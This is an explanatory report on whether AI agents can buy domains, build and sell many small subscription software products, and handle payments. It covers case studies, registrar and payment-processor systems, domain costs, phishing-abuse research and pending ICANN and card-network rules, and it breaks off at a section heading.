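# AI agents that buy domains and launch many small software products: feasibility, economics and timing

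## What the scenario is and how much of it exists

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps without a person dictating each one. People already use agents to build and run small online businesses. In a more ambitious scenario, agents would register internet domains, build small software products, sell them by subscription and keep them running, hundreds or thousands at a time, with little or no human direction. Most of the technology this requires exists as of December 2026, but it is still unclear whether agents can do all of this profitably without a person choosing and managing each product.

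A model cannot buy a domain or send an invoice by itself. It needs a harness, the software around it that supplies its tools, memory, schedule and limits. When the payments company Stripe tested how well agents could connect software to its payment system, it gave every model the same harness, with a terminal, a browser and search tools for Stripe's own material.

The products in the scenario are mostly micro-SaaS (software as a service), small web programs that usually do one narrow job and are sold by subscription. Each normally has its own domain, an address such as example.com, which its owner rents by the year through a registrar, a company accredited to register names for customers. Monthly recurring revenue is a product's monthly subscription income, and churn is the share of paying customers who cancel in a month. A tool with 40 subscribers at $10 a month has monthly recurring revenue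 of $400. At 5% churn, two of the 40 leave every month, and the average customer stays for 20 months and pays $200 in total. The owner must find two new customers a month to keep the product from shrinking.

### One product from idea to closure

An agent built StyleFits, a web app that suggests outfits, haircuts and colours from a user's photo. Listen Labs' *Our intern built the first zero-person business* describes the process in unusual detail. The account is also an advertisement, because Listen Labs sells customer interviews and the agent relied on them heavily, but it reports the losses openly.

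An intern told the agent to create "a viral app" using the company's interviews and to build it on new image models, and the agent came up with the idea. It first interviewed 200 people about their everyday frustrations and found about ten recurring complaints. For each complaint, it started helper agents to build ten concepts, then tested all 100 on more interviewees. Debt and job trouble were painful, but people doubted that an app could solve them. That left a common worry among people aged 18 to 25 about how they look and what to wear.

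The product then needs a domain name. An agent can search for an available name and, since April, register it through a joint system from Cloudflare (2026) and Stripe. A person must first log in to Stripe, accept Cloudflare's terms and add a payment method.

Agents handle the code best. Listen Labs' agent wrote and deployed a first version of its app, LooksMax, which scored users' looks. In interviews, it then found that 72% of interviewees disliked the name and 75% hesitated or refused to pay the $1 fee, so it rebuilt the app as a stylist. A person had to paste in the live keys for Stripe and the database service Supabase. These keys are secret codes that let an app use its owner's accounts.

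The agent first charged $5 for eight reports. That seemed expensive to people who compared the app with free ChatGPT, so the agent cut the price to $3 and made the first report free.

For marketing, the agent tested messages in interviews, made the images with an image model and launched the advertisements on Meta's platforms. It could not open the advertising account itself because that required a selfie and an identity document. Whenever it met an obstacle like this, it wrote a task and a staff member carried it out. "Zero-person" in the title therefore means that nobody directed the work step by step, although several people took part.

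More than 400 users paid, and the app earned $1,293. Listen Labs spent $2,000 on the advertisements, so its customer acquisition cost (marketing spending per new paying customer) was roughly $5, while each customer paid about $3. The real loss was larger, because these figures leave out the cost of the 2,000 interviews and the 163.2 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). StyleFits sells packs of reports rather than subscriptions, so its sales can't be used to measure churn.

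On NanoCorp, a platform for AI-run businesses, agents read incoming customer email, sort it by intent and send replies, according to Noqta (2026). The company considers first-line support, which covers routine questions, ready for real use. The owner has to handle disputed refunds and legal threats.

Closing a product properly means ending the billing, settling refunds, deleting customers' data and letting the domain lapse. An agent could do all of this, but a person usually decides whether to close the product. In the small project described in Rogue Agents' *Building in public with AI agents* (2026), for example, the human founder approves anything that the team cannot easily undo, and a closure is hard to undo. Listen Labs kept StyleFits online after it had lost money, which is reasonable for an experiment, but an operator with a thousand products could not be that patient with each one.

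People did a few small tasks for StyleFits, each because an outside company wanted to know who it was dealing with. These tasks are a minor inconvenience for one product, but an operator launching a thousand products might have to repeat them a thousand times unless many of the products can share the same accounts.

### Four versions of the scenario

Discussions of "AI-run businesses" often conflate four arrangements that differ in who chooses the products and who is responsible for them. Here, the operator is the person or company that owns and funds the agents and is legally responsible for them. A fleet is a group of agents that together launch and run many products.

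| Version | Who chooses the products | Who owns and funds them | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building on request | A person, or an agent on a single assignment | That person or company | In common use |
| 2. Business platform | Each customer, with an agent's advice | Each customer | In use, with thousands of businesses by the platforms' own count |
| 3. Operator's fleet | The agents, within a budget | One operator | Components exist; the whole is unproven |
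| 4. Ownerless agents | The agents | The agents, from funds they hold | Software exists; the whole is unproven |

AI now commonly builds software at a person's request. *How AI is powering the next wave of micro-SaaS entrepreneurs* (Jones, 2026) describes solo founders and tiny teams who use AI coding tools to launch profitable products in weeks rather than months. StyleFits is an extreme example because the agent also chose the product, but it had one assignment and launched only one business.

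Business platforms do this for many owners at once. Polsia raised $30 million at a $250 million valuation while its founder was the only employee, according to Bloomberg Adria's *Jedan zaposleni, 250 miliona dolara i problem koji tek dolazi* (2026). NanoCorp claims that more than 6,000 businesses were created within a month, according to Journal du Net's *NanoCorp* (2026). Journal du Net's reporter tested NanoCorp with an invented company that checks whether AI agents can find and understand a firm's website. On NanoCorp, a "CEO" agent delegates work to specialised agents. Before any of them built anything, the platform held a "founding interview" in which it searched for competitors, asked questions to sharpen the project, and proposed prices and ways to reach customers. The reporter supplied the business idea and had written the pitch with another AI tool.

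A platform with 6,000 businesses differs from an operator with a fleet of 6,000 because the platform's businesses have human owners, who bring the ideas, take the risk and notice when something is wrong. A Hacker News user asked the founder of NanoCorp why, if the companies are so good and so autonomous, NanoCorp doesn't run a thousand of them itself. The founder replied that NanoCorp's own companies make money, but less than some of its users' companies do, because "we do not have the best ideas" and because NanoCorp cannot give each company the attention that a founder would. NanoCorp sells to founders, so it has a commercial interest in saying that they matter, but its founder was also conceding a weakness in the product. An operator running a fleet without human owners would have to supply both many good ideas and sustained attention to each business.

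Paperclip, an open-source program, organises a fleet of agents as a company, with an organisation chart, goals, budgets and points where work waits for a person's approval. Ganglani (2026) spent a weekend trying to build a "zero-human" company with it and concluded in *Paperclip AI Review 2026* that such a company still needs a human. An organisation chart does not solve the harder problem of deciding which ideas get money, how long a weak product may run, and when to stop. Listen Labs' agent did some of this by interviewing people before launch to cut 100 concepts down to one. A fleet could instead launch many of the candidates and see which ones customers pay for, which gives better evidence but costs more per idea.

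Ownerless agents would do the same work with their own money, and nobody would direct them or be responsible for them. Conway Research has published software intended for this. An agent holds a cryptocurrency wallet and stops running when it can no longer pay for its computing, but a person still writes its first instructions.

The first two versions exist, and disagreement about them concerns how well they work. The open question is whether the other two can.

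### From a test of intelligence to a demand for permission

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave the idea its best-known form in July 2023. Alan Turing had proposed in 1950 to judge a machine by whether its conversation could pass for a person's. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, Suleyman (2023) thought that language models had almost passed that test, and that passing it revealed little about what they could accomplish. He proposed instead giving an AI $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The AI would have to research and design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. A human would still approve some steps, open the bank account and sign the documents, so the AI he described would have an owner.

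Suleyman wrote that two technical gaps remained, in planning that joins many smaller goals into one process and in reliable memory. He thought an AI might pass the test in "as little as two years", and he wanted a public conversation, and probably a pause, before anyone put such a system into use. In January 2026, some six months past that date, Suleyman, by then head of Microsoft's AI division, still described the test as a milestone to watch for. His new wording, as reported in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026), dropped the retail platform and the deadline and added the word "legally".

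If Suleyman's challenge did not require a retail platform, software would count too. An agent selling software doesn't need factories or warehouses, but small subscriptions add up slowly. If each product brought in $400 a month, it would take about 420 products to make $1 million in six months, before costs. This is one reason people who take up the challenge with micro-SaaS in mind soon turn to running many products.

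By 2026 some developers were arguing that AI systems were limited by what people let them do, and no longer by their intelligence. Conway Research's *Automaton* says that the most capable AI system in the world "cannot buy a $5 server", register a domain or pay for the computer it runs on. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected on safety grounds. He warned that more autonomy without strong alignment to human aims could increase systemic risk, according to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate*. His objection does not address whether AI systems are in fact unable to do these things, which needs to be examined separately.

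Banna wrote in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls* that agents can now write code and connect to payment systems on their own, but that setting up accounts, managing credentials and provisioning infrastructure are "still too hard" for them. Banna leads the product Stripe offers to solve this problem, and so has an interest in emphasizing it. But the same pattern appears in the StyleFits case, where identity checks and keys stopped an agent that had managed the coding without help.

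Other problems in that case had nothing to do with permission. An early study suggested that people needed to trust the product before they would pay. The agent built LooksMax without acting on this, and added a trust signal only after rediscovering it several studies later. Listen Labs remarks that a human researcher would have carried the finding forward. The lapse is similar to the memory problem that Suleyman had described three years earlier. Winning a customer worth $3 also cost $5, which no permission would have changed. The permission argument explains why agents need people at the start of a business, but it explains much less about why the business then fails to make money.

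### Counting agents and counting people

Any claim that agents did something alone needs checking. The clearest warning comes from outside business. Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents only, opened on 28 January 2026. Within days it reported 1.5 million registered agents, which appeared to be founding a religion and drafting manifestos against humanity. Its human founder had asked AI to build the site, and said publicly that AI had written every line of the code. A wrong database setting let strangers read and edit everything on the site, including the agents' posts.

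Researchers at the security company Wiz found a security hole in Moltbook and examined its records. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Moltbook didn't limit how many agents a person could register with a simple loop. It also didn't check that an "agent" was an AI, so a person could post as one with a basic web request.

The ratio of agents to people is weaker evidence of human control than many readers thought, because someone who registers 88 agents may leave them all to run alone. An operator's fleet would have far more agents per person by design. Wiz established that the headline number counted registrations and that Moltbook could not tell whether a person or a machine had written a given post.

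*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) uses the timing of posts to estimate which Moltbook accounts were acting autonomously and which were prompted by people. Agents in OpenClaw, the harness behind Moltbook's agents, wake on a fixed "heartbeat", typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals. Human prompting makes those intervals less regular. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average length. A result below 0.5 suggests an agent running on its schedule, and one above 1.0 suggests human prompting. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were below 0.5 and 54.8% were above 1.0. Li also traced six viral episodes and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

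Timing is only indirect evidence of whether a person is operating an account, because a person can put a script on a timer and an agent can post irregularly without human prompting. Li's measure of promotional and similar content showed no relation to the timing groups, so it did not corroborate them. A 44-hour shutdown provided better evidence. Every agent needed new credentials afterward, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, against 36.9% overall, as one would expect if people were operating them. Over fourteen days, Li found posts and comments from 55,932 agents, less than 4% of the number that Moltbook had advertised. Meta had nevertheless announced a deal to buy Moltbook by March (Fortune, 2026).

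Figures for AI-run businesses can be misread in the same way. NanoCorp's figure of 6,000 counts businesses created, which is the equivalent of Moltbook's registrations. It doesn't show how many still operate, how many have a paying customer, or how much of the work their owners did. Even the number of agents depends on what is counted. Rogue Agents lists three agents and one human, but also mentions another AI that coordinates the three. The project's log is more useful because it records waiting-list sign-ups and revenue, both of which were zero on 15 October 2026.

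## Registering domains and setting up hosting

To put a finished web app online, an agent needs an account with a hosting company, a way to pay and an API token. An API (application programming interface) lets one program send commands to another, and the token is a secret code that proves the program has permission. Hosting companies designed their sign-up pages for people, which made all three hard for an agent to get.

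Two releases in April 2026 removed much of that obstacle. On 15 April, Cloudflare, a website hosting and security company that is also a registrar, released a test version of an API for buying domains. Cloudflare's *Register domains wherever you build* (2026) named AI agents among the intended users and offered domains at cost. On 30 April, Cloudflare and Stripe launched their joint system, which also opens the hosting account and arranges payment.

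### How the Cloudflare and Stripe system works

The user installs Stripe's command-line program and its Stripe Projects extension, logs in to Stripe and starts a new project. The user can then ask an agent to build an app and put it on a new domain.

The agent first requests a catalogue of available services. Cloudflare says the list is long enough to overwhelm a person, but an agent can read all of it and pick what the app needs. The user does not need to know which Cloudflare product hosts a website, or even that Cloudflare sells domains.

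Stripe then confirms the logged-in user's identity to Cloudflare. If the user's email address has no Cloudflare account, Cloudflare immediately creates one and returns credentials for the agent to use. A user who already has an account grants access through an ordinary permission screen. These steps identify who is buying the hosting, but accepting money from customers involves separate KYC ("know your customer") checks.

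When the agent buys something, Stripe attaches a payment token that lets Cloudflare bill the user without the agent seeing the card number. The agent can spend up to $100 a month with each provider unless the user raises the limit. The agent registers the domain and puts the app online at that address.

A person still logs in to Stripe, accepts Cloudflare's terms and adds a payment method if one is missing. InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* lists a fourth human step, deciding whether to merge the agent's code into the main version of the app. Careful software teams have a person make that decision, but the system does not require it.

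A thousand products can share one account for domains and hosting, so nobody has to repeat the sign-up for each. Cloudflare requires a payment method, a default contact and an accepted registration agreement before the first domain purchase, according to its developer guide, *Registrar API* (2026), and the agent can reuse all three for later domains.

With fewer human steps, people also have fewer chances to catch a mistake. A Hacker News commenter noticed that in Cloudflare's demonstration video, the user asked for superseal.club but the agent took superseal.cc. Patrick Hughes, a developer quoted by InfoQ, described how an agent could keep retrying a faulty request overnight and run up $400 in charges on a $5 task. The default cap would limit that loss to $100 at any one provider, but it wouldn't prevent an $11 purchase of the wrong domain.

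Cloudflare does not refund completed registrations. In its guide, it tells agents to check the name and price immediately before buying and to show the price to the user. In a fleet, nobody watches each purchase, so the operator would need software that checks every order against the plan and rejects any that don't match.

Stripe Projects now covers most of the services a small web product needs. Stripe lists the hosting companies Vercel, Netlify and Render, the database services Supabase and Neon, and tools for sign-in, email and analytics. It also offers templates, including one for a subscription product with user accounts, a database and billing. A person had to paste Supabase's keys into StyleFits, whereas Stripe Projects can create the database and pass the keys to the agent.

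Some developers doubt that accounts opened this way will serve their owners well. One Hacker News commenter recalled that the hosting company Fly.io used to create Sentry error-tracking accounts that users could reach only through Fly.io and could not move. Stripe says Projects sets up services in accounts the user owns, which should avoid this problem. The claim is worth testing before putting hundreds of products on the system, since moving them later could take a lot of work.

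InfoQ found no equivalent at the other big cloud companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all still required a person to open the account and manage the credentials.

### Other registrars that sell to agents

Registrars such as Namecheap and DNSimple already had APIs, which a capable agent can use directly. The newer products need less setup. Most use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, so a user can add a registrar to an assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT and ask for a domain in ordinary language.

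In July 2025, the registrar name.com launched what it called the first "AI-native" registrar platform, which it announced in *name.com Modernizes Domains for the Age of Agentic AI*. NameSilo released an official MCP server in March 2026, according to a comparison by OSIR, a competing registrar, which also lists one from GoDaddy. Webhosting.today's *AI agents can now register domains* (2026) describes Sherlock Domains, a service built specifically for agents that does not require a browser login. According to NiceNIC's *Domain APIs for AI Agents*, its customers can fund their balances with cryptocurrency.

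OSIR's *Your AI Agent Can Now Buy the Domain Too* (2026) describes an example purchase in which a user asks an assistant for a particular .com name. The assistant finds that the name is available, quotes $10.39 for the year plus a $0.20 fee and card processing, and offers to top up the user's balance from a stored card. The user then only has to confirm, and owns the domain about three seconds later. An operator who trusts the agent could presumably approve the purchase in advance.

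Porkbun designed its tools with AI agents in mind. Their entry in Anthropic's directory of tools for Claude, *Porkbun* (2026), dates from August. Porkbun's software labels each purchase request so that repeating it does not cause a second charge, which addresses one form of the retry problem Hughes described. An operator can also restrict an API key to particular domains, so that an agent working on one product cannot change the address of another.

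It is unknown how many domains agents buy through these services. CircleID's *DNIB Reports 411.6 Million Domain Name Registrations in Q3 2026* puts the year's growth at 33.0 million domains but does not separate agents from other buyers. According to MarketBeat, the chief executive of VeriSign, which runs .com, told analysts that AI tools make it easier to find a name and build a site, but that he found it difficult to separate their effect on demand from that of registrars' marketing. Even registrars may struggle to count agents' purchases, because an order through an ordinary API can look the same whether an agent or a simple script sent it.

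### What a registration requires

Every domain has a registrant, the person or organisation that holds it. The sample record in Cloudflare's guide lists a name, an organisation, an email address, a phone number and a postal address. An agent can fill these in, but the details must belong to a person or organisation that can hold the domain.

ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the domain name system and accredits registrars, requires registrars to collect accurate contact details but allows them up to 15 days after registration to verify the details. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025), a study funded by ICANN, tested how much registrars check before registration by opening accounts with them. Of 31 registrars, 26 sent a confirmation email, six checked that the phone number worked, and seven objected to a postal code with missing digits.

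An agent that can read the operator's mailbox would pass the most common of these checks, which is confirming an email address. Confirmation shows that a message arrived and something responded to it, but does not prove identity. The stricter checks are also little trouble for an honest operator, since the same verified details can be reused for every domain in the account.

The researchers also tried to buy names that should have raised suspicion, stopping just before payment. No registrar warned them about a random string of 20 characters, and only two registrars blocked names containing well-known brands. One recommended facebook-login-page.company for "a secure and official login page for Facebook users". A fleet that invents hundreds of names will sometimes pick one that resembles a trademark, and its operator cannot rely on the registrar to notice. The trademark's owner can challenge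 the name after it is registered through ICANN's dispute procedures.

Registrants have to renew their domains, usually every year. Cloudflare's API leaves automatic renewal off by default, and as of August 2026 it had no command to renew a domain or update its contact details. If an agent doesn't turn automatic renewal on, a product with paying customers could lose its domain after a year. The default is convenient for failed products, whose domains lapse without anyone cancelling them. Porkbun's and OSIR's tools do let agents renew domains.

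### What a thousand domains cost

VeriSign raised the wholesale price of a .com domain from $10.26 to $10.97 a year on 1 November 2026, as Domain Name Wire's *VeriSign announces price increase* (2026) had reported in April. ICANN's $0.20 fee brings the registrar's cost to $11.17, according to *com Wholesale Price Rises to $11.17 on November 1, 2026* (2026). At that price, 1,000 domains cost $11,170 a year, and most registrars add a markup. VeriSign can raise its price by up to 7% in each remaining year of its contract. If it raises the price by the full 7% each year, the wholesale price will reach $13.42, and 1,000 domains will cost $13,620 a year with ICANN's fee.

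Registering many domains is a small expense for a company, though not for a hobbyist. Listen Labs spent $2,000 on advertising StyleFits, which would have paid for 179 .com domains for a year.

The default spending cap of $100 a month limits an agent much more than the price of domains does. At $11.17 each, the agent could buy eight domains a month, so 1,000 purchases would take 125 months, or more than ten years. If renewals count toward the cap, the portfolio would stop growing at 96 domains, because from the thirteenth month, renewing the eight domains bought a year earlier would leave too little to buy another. Any paid hosting from Cloudflare would come out of the same $100.

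An operator can remove this obstacle by raising the cap. Cloudflare says the cap is for customers who worry that an agent might "go a bit overboard" and buy dozens of domains. It was not designed to stop someone who wants a thousand domains and can pay for them.

An operator can also save money by putting new products on subdomains, such as invoices.example.com and recipes.example.com, which need no separate registration, and buying a domain only for those that find customers. Some other domain endings cost far less than .com in the first year. In the INFERMAL data, registration prices started at $0.78, although renewals typically cost more. An operator who closes most products within a year would rarely pay the renewal price.

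Phishers, who set up fake websites to steal passwords and payment details, also need many domains. They usually need them only for a short time, so they care little about renewal prices. Registrars therefore have reason to be suspicious of a new customer who buys cheap domains in bulk, even one who intends to sell software.

### What attracts abusive registrations

Customers registered nearly 85 million new domains under generic endings such as .com in 2025, according to Interisle's *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market*. By mid-May 2026, 8.5 million of them, or 10%, were on blocklists for malicious activity, and Interisle projects that the true share may be closer to 20%.

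INFERMAL examined why attackers prefer some registrars to others. Nosyk and colleagues began with 534,000 web addresses that three phishing blocklists had reported between August 2023 and January 2024. Many phishing pages sit on legitimate websites that have been hacked. To exclude these, the researchers kept only domains that were less than 90 days old when they appeared on a blocklist and that a registrar or registry later disabled. They could match 14,474 of these domains with daily data on prices and services from 31 registrars.

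They then modelled the number of phishing domains for each combination of registrar and domain ending, such as NameSilo and .top. The model estimates how that number varies with one feature when its other features stay the same.

| Feature of the registrar or ending | Associated change in phishing domains |
|---|---|
| API for registering domains or opening accounts | +401% |
| Free web hosting | +88% |
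| Each dollar of discount | +49% |
| Cryptocurrency accepted | +30% |
| Each dollar off the registration price | +6.6% |
| Restrictions on who may register | −63% |
| Email or phone check before purchase | −70% |
| Bank transfer accepted | −74% |

The API result is the most relevant to agents. Combinations with an API had about five times as many phishing domains as otherwise similar combinations without one. An API lets an attacker automate registration. According to ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025), attackers used unrestricted APIs to open many accounts and claim a first-time customer discount on each. The phishing domains cost $4.71 on average, compared with $8.62 for legitimate ones.

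The 401% figure is still weak evidence that APIs cause abuse. None of the model's 14 features measures registrar size, and a large registrar will have more phishing domains simply because it has more domains. Having an API is also a property of the registrar, so the model's 1,066 combinations contain only a few dozen independent cases of it. Free security certificates are useful to phishers, yet they were associated with 81% fewer phishing domains, which is hard to explain as cause and effect. The model's results probably reflect other differences between registrars.

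A second model compared individual phishing domains with about 15,400 legitimate ones, sampled to reflect registrars' market shares. The researchers highlighted only two features that distinguished the groups. Each dollar of discount raised the odds that a domain was malicious by 1.3%, and restrictions lowered them by about 19%. API access was not one of the two features, which suggests that legitimate customers also favour registrars with APIs and that closing the APIs would inconvenience many of them.

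The study's data end in January 2024, before registrars began selling to agents, so they cannot show whether agents have made abuse worse. The findings do explain why the new tools worry people who fight abuse. Many of the tools offer automated registration, and NiceNIC's also accepts cryptocurrency, both of which the study associates with phishing. A fairly mild remedy would be to check an email address or phone number before the sale, which was associated with 70% fewer phishing domains and would take an honest operator a few minutes per account.

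### Limits on bulk registration

Some registrars and registries already restrict large or unknown buyers. GoDaddy left its API open during the INFERMAL study, but by June 2024 it had limited some functions to customers with a minimum number of domains or a paid membership. Customers needed at least 50 domains to check name availability through the API. Norway's registry verifies the identity of everyone who registers a .no domain and limits how many each holder can have. This policy has reduced abuse, according to Digital Watch's *WS #280 the DNS Trust Horizon Safeguarding Digital Identity*.

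Registrants can easily avoid the rules for one domain ending by choosing another. Nosyk and colleagues cite earlier research which found that spammers moved elsewhere when China's registry began to demand documents from registrants and raised its minimum price from about $0.15 to $10. An AI agent selling software in English would lose little by avoiding Norway's .no.

European law applies more widely. Article 28 of NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive, requires registries and registrars to keep accurate registration data and to have procedures for verifying it. Nosyk and colleagues summarise the requirement as verifying at least one contact method. This makes it harder to register under false details, but it does not limit how many domains a verified customer can register.

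ICANN's proposals could affect fleets more directly. In December 2025, the council of its Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), which makes ICANN's policy for generic endings, voted to start two policy processes on abuse, one about domains that belong to the same attacker and one about new customers' access to bulk registration.

Under the current contract, a registrar that receives an abuse report need only assess the reported domain, so an attacker with a hundred phishing sites may lose them one at a time. GNSO's *DNSAM PDP 1 Initial Report* (2026), published on 18 August, proposes requiring registrars with good evidence of abuse on one domain to investigate associated domains too. Signs of association include a shared account or registrant, similar names and shared technical infrastructure. "Abuse" here means phishing, malware and a few related attacks, so a useless product or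 an annoying advertisement would not trigger an investigation.

Almost any fleet would match those signs, because one operator would probably hold all its domains in a few accounts and host them in the same way. A single phishing site could lead the registrar to investigate hundreds of harmless products. Under the working group's protections, registrars must investigate in proportion to the evidence and should not assume that domains have the same malicious owner because they share some features. The duty also does not apply when an outsider has hacked or misused a legitimate domain. This matters for micro-SaaS because a tool that lets customers publish pages may end up hosting someone else's phishing page. The registrar would still have to work out whether the domain was malicious or a legitimate one that had been hacked or misused, so the operator would want a person or a reliable agent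 to answer the registrar's questions quickly.

These recommendations are preliminary. The public had 40 days to comment, and the working group planned to begin its review at ICANN's meeting in Bali, according to CADE's *ICANN opens public comment on DNS abuse mitigation proposals*. The GNSO's council and ICANN's board must approve a final report before it binds registrars.

The second process is at an earlier stage but targets bulk buying more directly. GNSO (2025) described its purpose as adding "friction for new customer accounts" before they can use high-volume registration tools. Murphy (2026), in *ICANN rules could hamper agentic AI domain regs*, reported in July that the draft charter no longer singled out APIs and would instead keep new or untrusted accounts from registering domains "at scale", by any technical means, until they showed basic trustworthiness. The draft does not mention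 agents, but Murphy thinks the drafters clearly had them in mind.

Nobody has yet decided how many domains count as "at scale" or how a customer would earn trust. Murphy expects ICANN to approve a policy at the end of 2027 at the earliest, with the rules perhaps taking effect in 2028. A commenter on the article argued that most registrars already screen customers before giving them API access, in which case the policy would mainly affect the few that don't.

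If ICANN adopts such a rule, an established company with a long payment history would probably qualify for bulk registration easily. A new operator might have to start with a few domains and wait, or spread its purchases over several registrars. Opening many accounts to get around the limit would be a poor option for an honest business, because phishers did the same to exploit the first-time discounts.

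## Payments, legal ownership and liability

Agents can now spend an operator's money with little help, but the operator must prove its identity to a payment company before it can collect money from customers. The operator's spending limit caps the loss if an agent overspends, but overcharging customers can cause the operator to lose its ability to take card payments, and with it the income from all its products.

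### How agents pay

If an agent holds a card number, anyone who tricks the agent into revealing it could use it anywhere. Payment tokens, such as the one Stripe passes to Cloudflare, avoid this risk. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes one kind, the shared payment token. Each token works for one seller, up to a maximum amount and until an expiry date, and the agent can revoke it. The seller sees only limited details, such as the card's brand and last four digits. Stripe also estimates for the seller how likely it is that a bot is using the token.

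Many sellers accept only ordinary cards. For these, Stripe's *Issuing for agents* describes virtual cards that a business can create for each of its agents. The operator can limit how much a card spends and at what types of business, or create a card that expires after one purchase. The operator's software can also approve or decline each payment, but if it does not respond within two seconds, Stripe applies the card's default rules, so those rules should be strict.

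These controls cover part of the checking that a fleet needs. In Stripe's example, the approval request includes the seller, the amount and the operator's notes on the task, but not the item being bought. Software could use this information to block an unexpectedly large bill, but not to detect that an agent was buying the wrong domain.

Stripe also has a consumer version. Hill announced in *Giving agents the ability to pay* that agents could use Link, Stripe's digital wallet, if a person approved each request. According to Link's help page, approval requires a passkey, fingerprint or face scan, and the request soon expires. That would be unworkable for an operator whose agents make hundreds of purchases. Link also offers the option of approving a whole budget, according to *Give your agent a wallet you control*, which would suit such an operator better.

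Konrad (2026) reported in *Data* that about 200 agents used Link by October 2026, up from about 70 in September. These agents are assistant products, such as Meta's Muse, and each may have many users. The count does not show how much the agents spend or whether anyone uses them to run a business.

The card networks and large technology companies have their own schemes for linking an agent's payment to what the customer wanted. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, by the law firm FBT Gibbons, compares several of them.

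| Scheme | Backers | How it limits the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa | Digital signatures identify the agent, the customer and the payment, and the system rejects spending beyond the customer's limits |
| Agent Pay | Mastercard | The agent pays with a token that covers only what the customer authorised |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Stripe and OpenAI | A shared payment token works for one seller and one total |
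| Agent Payments Protocol | Google | Digital signatures record the customer's instructions and the contents of the basket |

These schemes have moved beyond demonstrations. Mastercard planned to enable Agent Pay for all its US cardholders by the 2025 holiday season. In July 2026, Visa (2026) announced that agents were making live purchases from participating sellers in Europe. Google has given its protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group developing common standards for payments by agents.

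Most of this work is aimed at shopping assistants, but a scheme Mastercard introduced in June 2026 is closer to what a fleet needs. It handles small, continuous payments between machines within an organisation's spending rules, according to Biometric Update's *Mastercard's AP4M enables small agentic payments at machine speed and scale*. An agent might use it to pay for data or computing a few cents at a time.

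Card rules distinguish payments that the cardholder makes from payments that a seller takes under an earlier agreement, such as a subscription renewal. FBT Gibbons points out that a purchase fits neither category when an agent picks the seller by itself. Banks' security checks can also block agents' purchases. A bank may see a purchase from a data centre, with no typing or screen activity, and text the cardholder a code. The agent usually can't receive the code, so the payment fails.

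Visa added rules for agents' payments on 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* reports that these rules make the cardholder responsible for the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". FBT Gibbons found no equivalent in Mastercard's public rules.

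Buyers have little protection under US law when an agent they authorised buys the wrong thing. Regulation E, which protects consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers, may not apply, because the consumer did authorise the agent. FBT Gibbons consider this a gap that no regulator has addressed. Regulation E also covers only consumer accounts, so an operator buying for a business could not rely on it anyway. An operator who paid in stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency, would also lose access to the card networks' dispute process. Operators should expect to pay for their agents' mistakes and set spending limits accordingly.

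### What it takes to get paid

A payment processor such as Stripe collects customers' card payments and sends the money to the seller's bank account. It first runs know-your-customer (KYC) checks on the seller. A US company must usually provide its legal name, tax number and bank account, and identify a person who controls it. It must also name its beneficial owners, typically anyone who ultimately owns at least 25% of it. An agent can fill in the form, but the people named on it may have to show identity documents.

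Processors are careful because they can lose money on a bad seller. A customer who disputes a card payment asks their bank to reverse it, which is called a chargeback. The seller loses the money and usually pays a fee as well. If the seller has disappeared or has no money, the processor may have to cover the loss. Processors therefore sometimes hold back part of a seller's income for a few months as a reserve.

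Fleets are likely to attract this kind of caution. According to the law firm Dilendorf, Stripe can revoke its approval of a business at any time and can take action if the business changes its model without Stripe's consent. Sellers who move into subscriptions or a new industry often learn this only when Stripe holds their money. An operator whose agents launch a new kind of product every week would be constantly changing its business model.

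The card networks also monitor disputes. Each month, Visa adds a seller's fraud reports to the seller's disputes and divides the total by the seller's number of payments (Visa, 2025). A payment that appears as both a fraud report and a dispute counts twice. Since April 2026, Visa has considered a ratio of 1.5% or more excessive in most major markets if the seller also has at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes that month.

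Mastercard's threshold is easier for a small company to reach. According to Stripe's *Dispute and fraud card monitoring programs*, it is 100 chargebacks in a month, provided they also equal at least 1.5% of the previous month's payments. Fines start at $1,000 in the second month above the threshold and eventually reach $100,000 a month, or $200,000 for sellers with the most chargebacks.

Few micro-SaaS products will ever have 1,500 disputes in a month, but Visa also monitors acquirers, the banks that process payments for sellers. It considers an acquirer's ratio across all its sellers "above standard" at 0.5% and "excessive" at 0.7%. The acquirer and the processor therefore have a reason to drop a small seller with many disputes long before Visa would act against that seller.

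Since October 2026, Visa has also run a programme in the Asia Pacific region to identify risky sellers before they have enough sales to reach the usual thresholds. Visa does not publish the criteria. If it confirms that a business is risky, banks can submit fraud disputes about old payments, even after the normal deadline. A fleet launching hundreds of products would have many businesses at this early stage.

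An operator can avoid some of this work by using a merchant of record, a company such as Paddle that legally sells the product to the customer on the operator's behalf. The merchant of record collects and pays sales taxes, handles chargebacks and puts its name on the customer's card statement. It takes a larger share of each sale than an ordinary payment processor does.

The operator still has to pass identity checks, support customers and bear the cost of refunds. It also remains responsible for whether the product works and how it handles personal data. Using Paddle would spare the operator of a fleet from filing tax returns in many countries, but Paddle must approve the website on each new domain before it can sell.

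### Can hundreds of products share one account?

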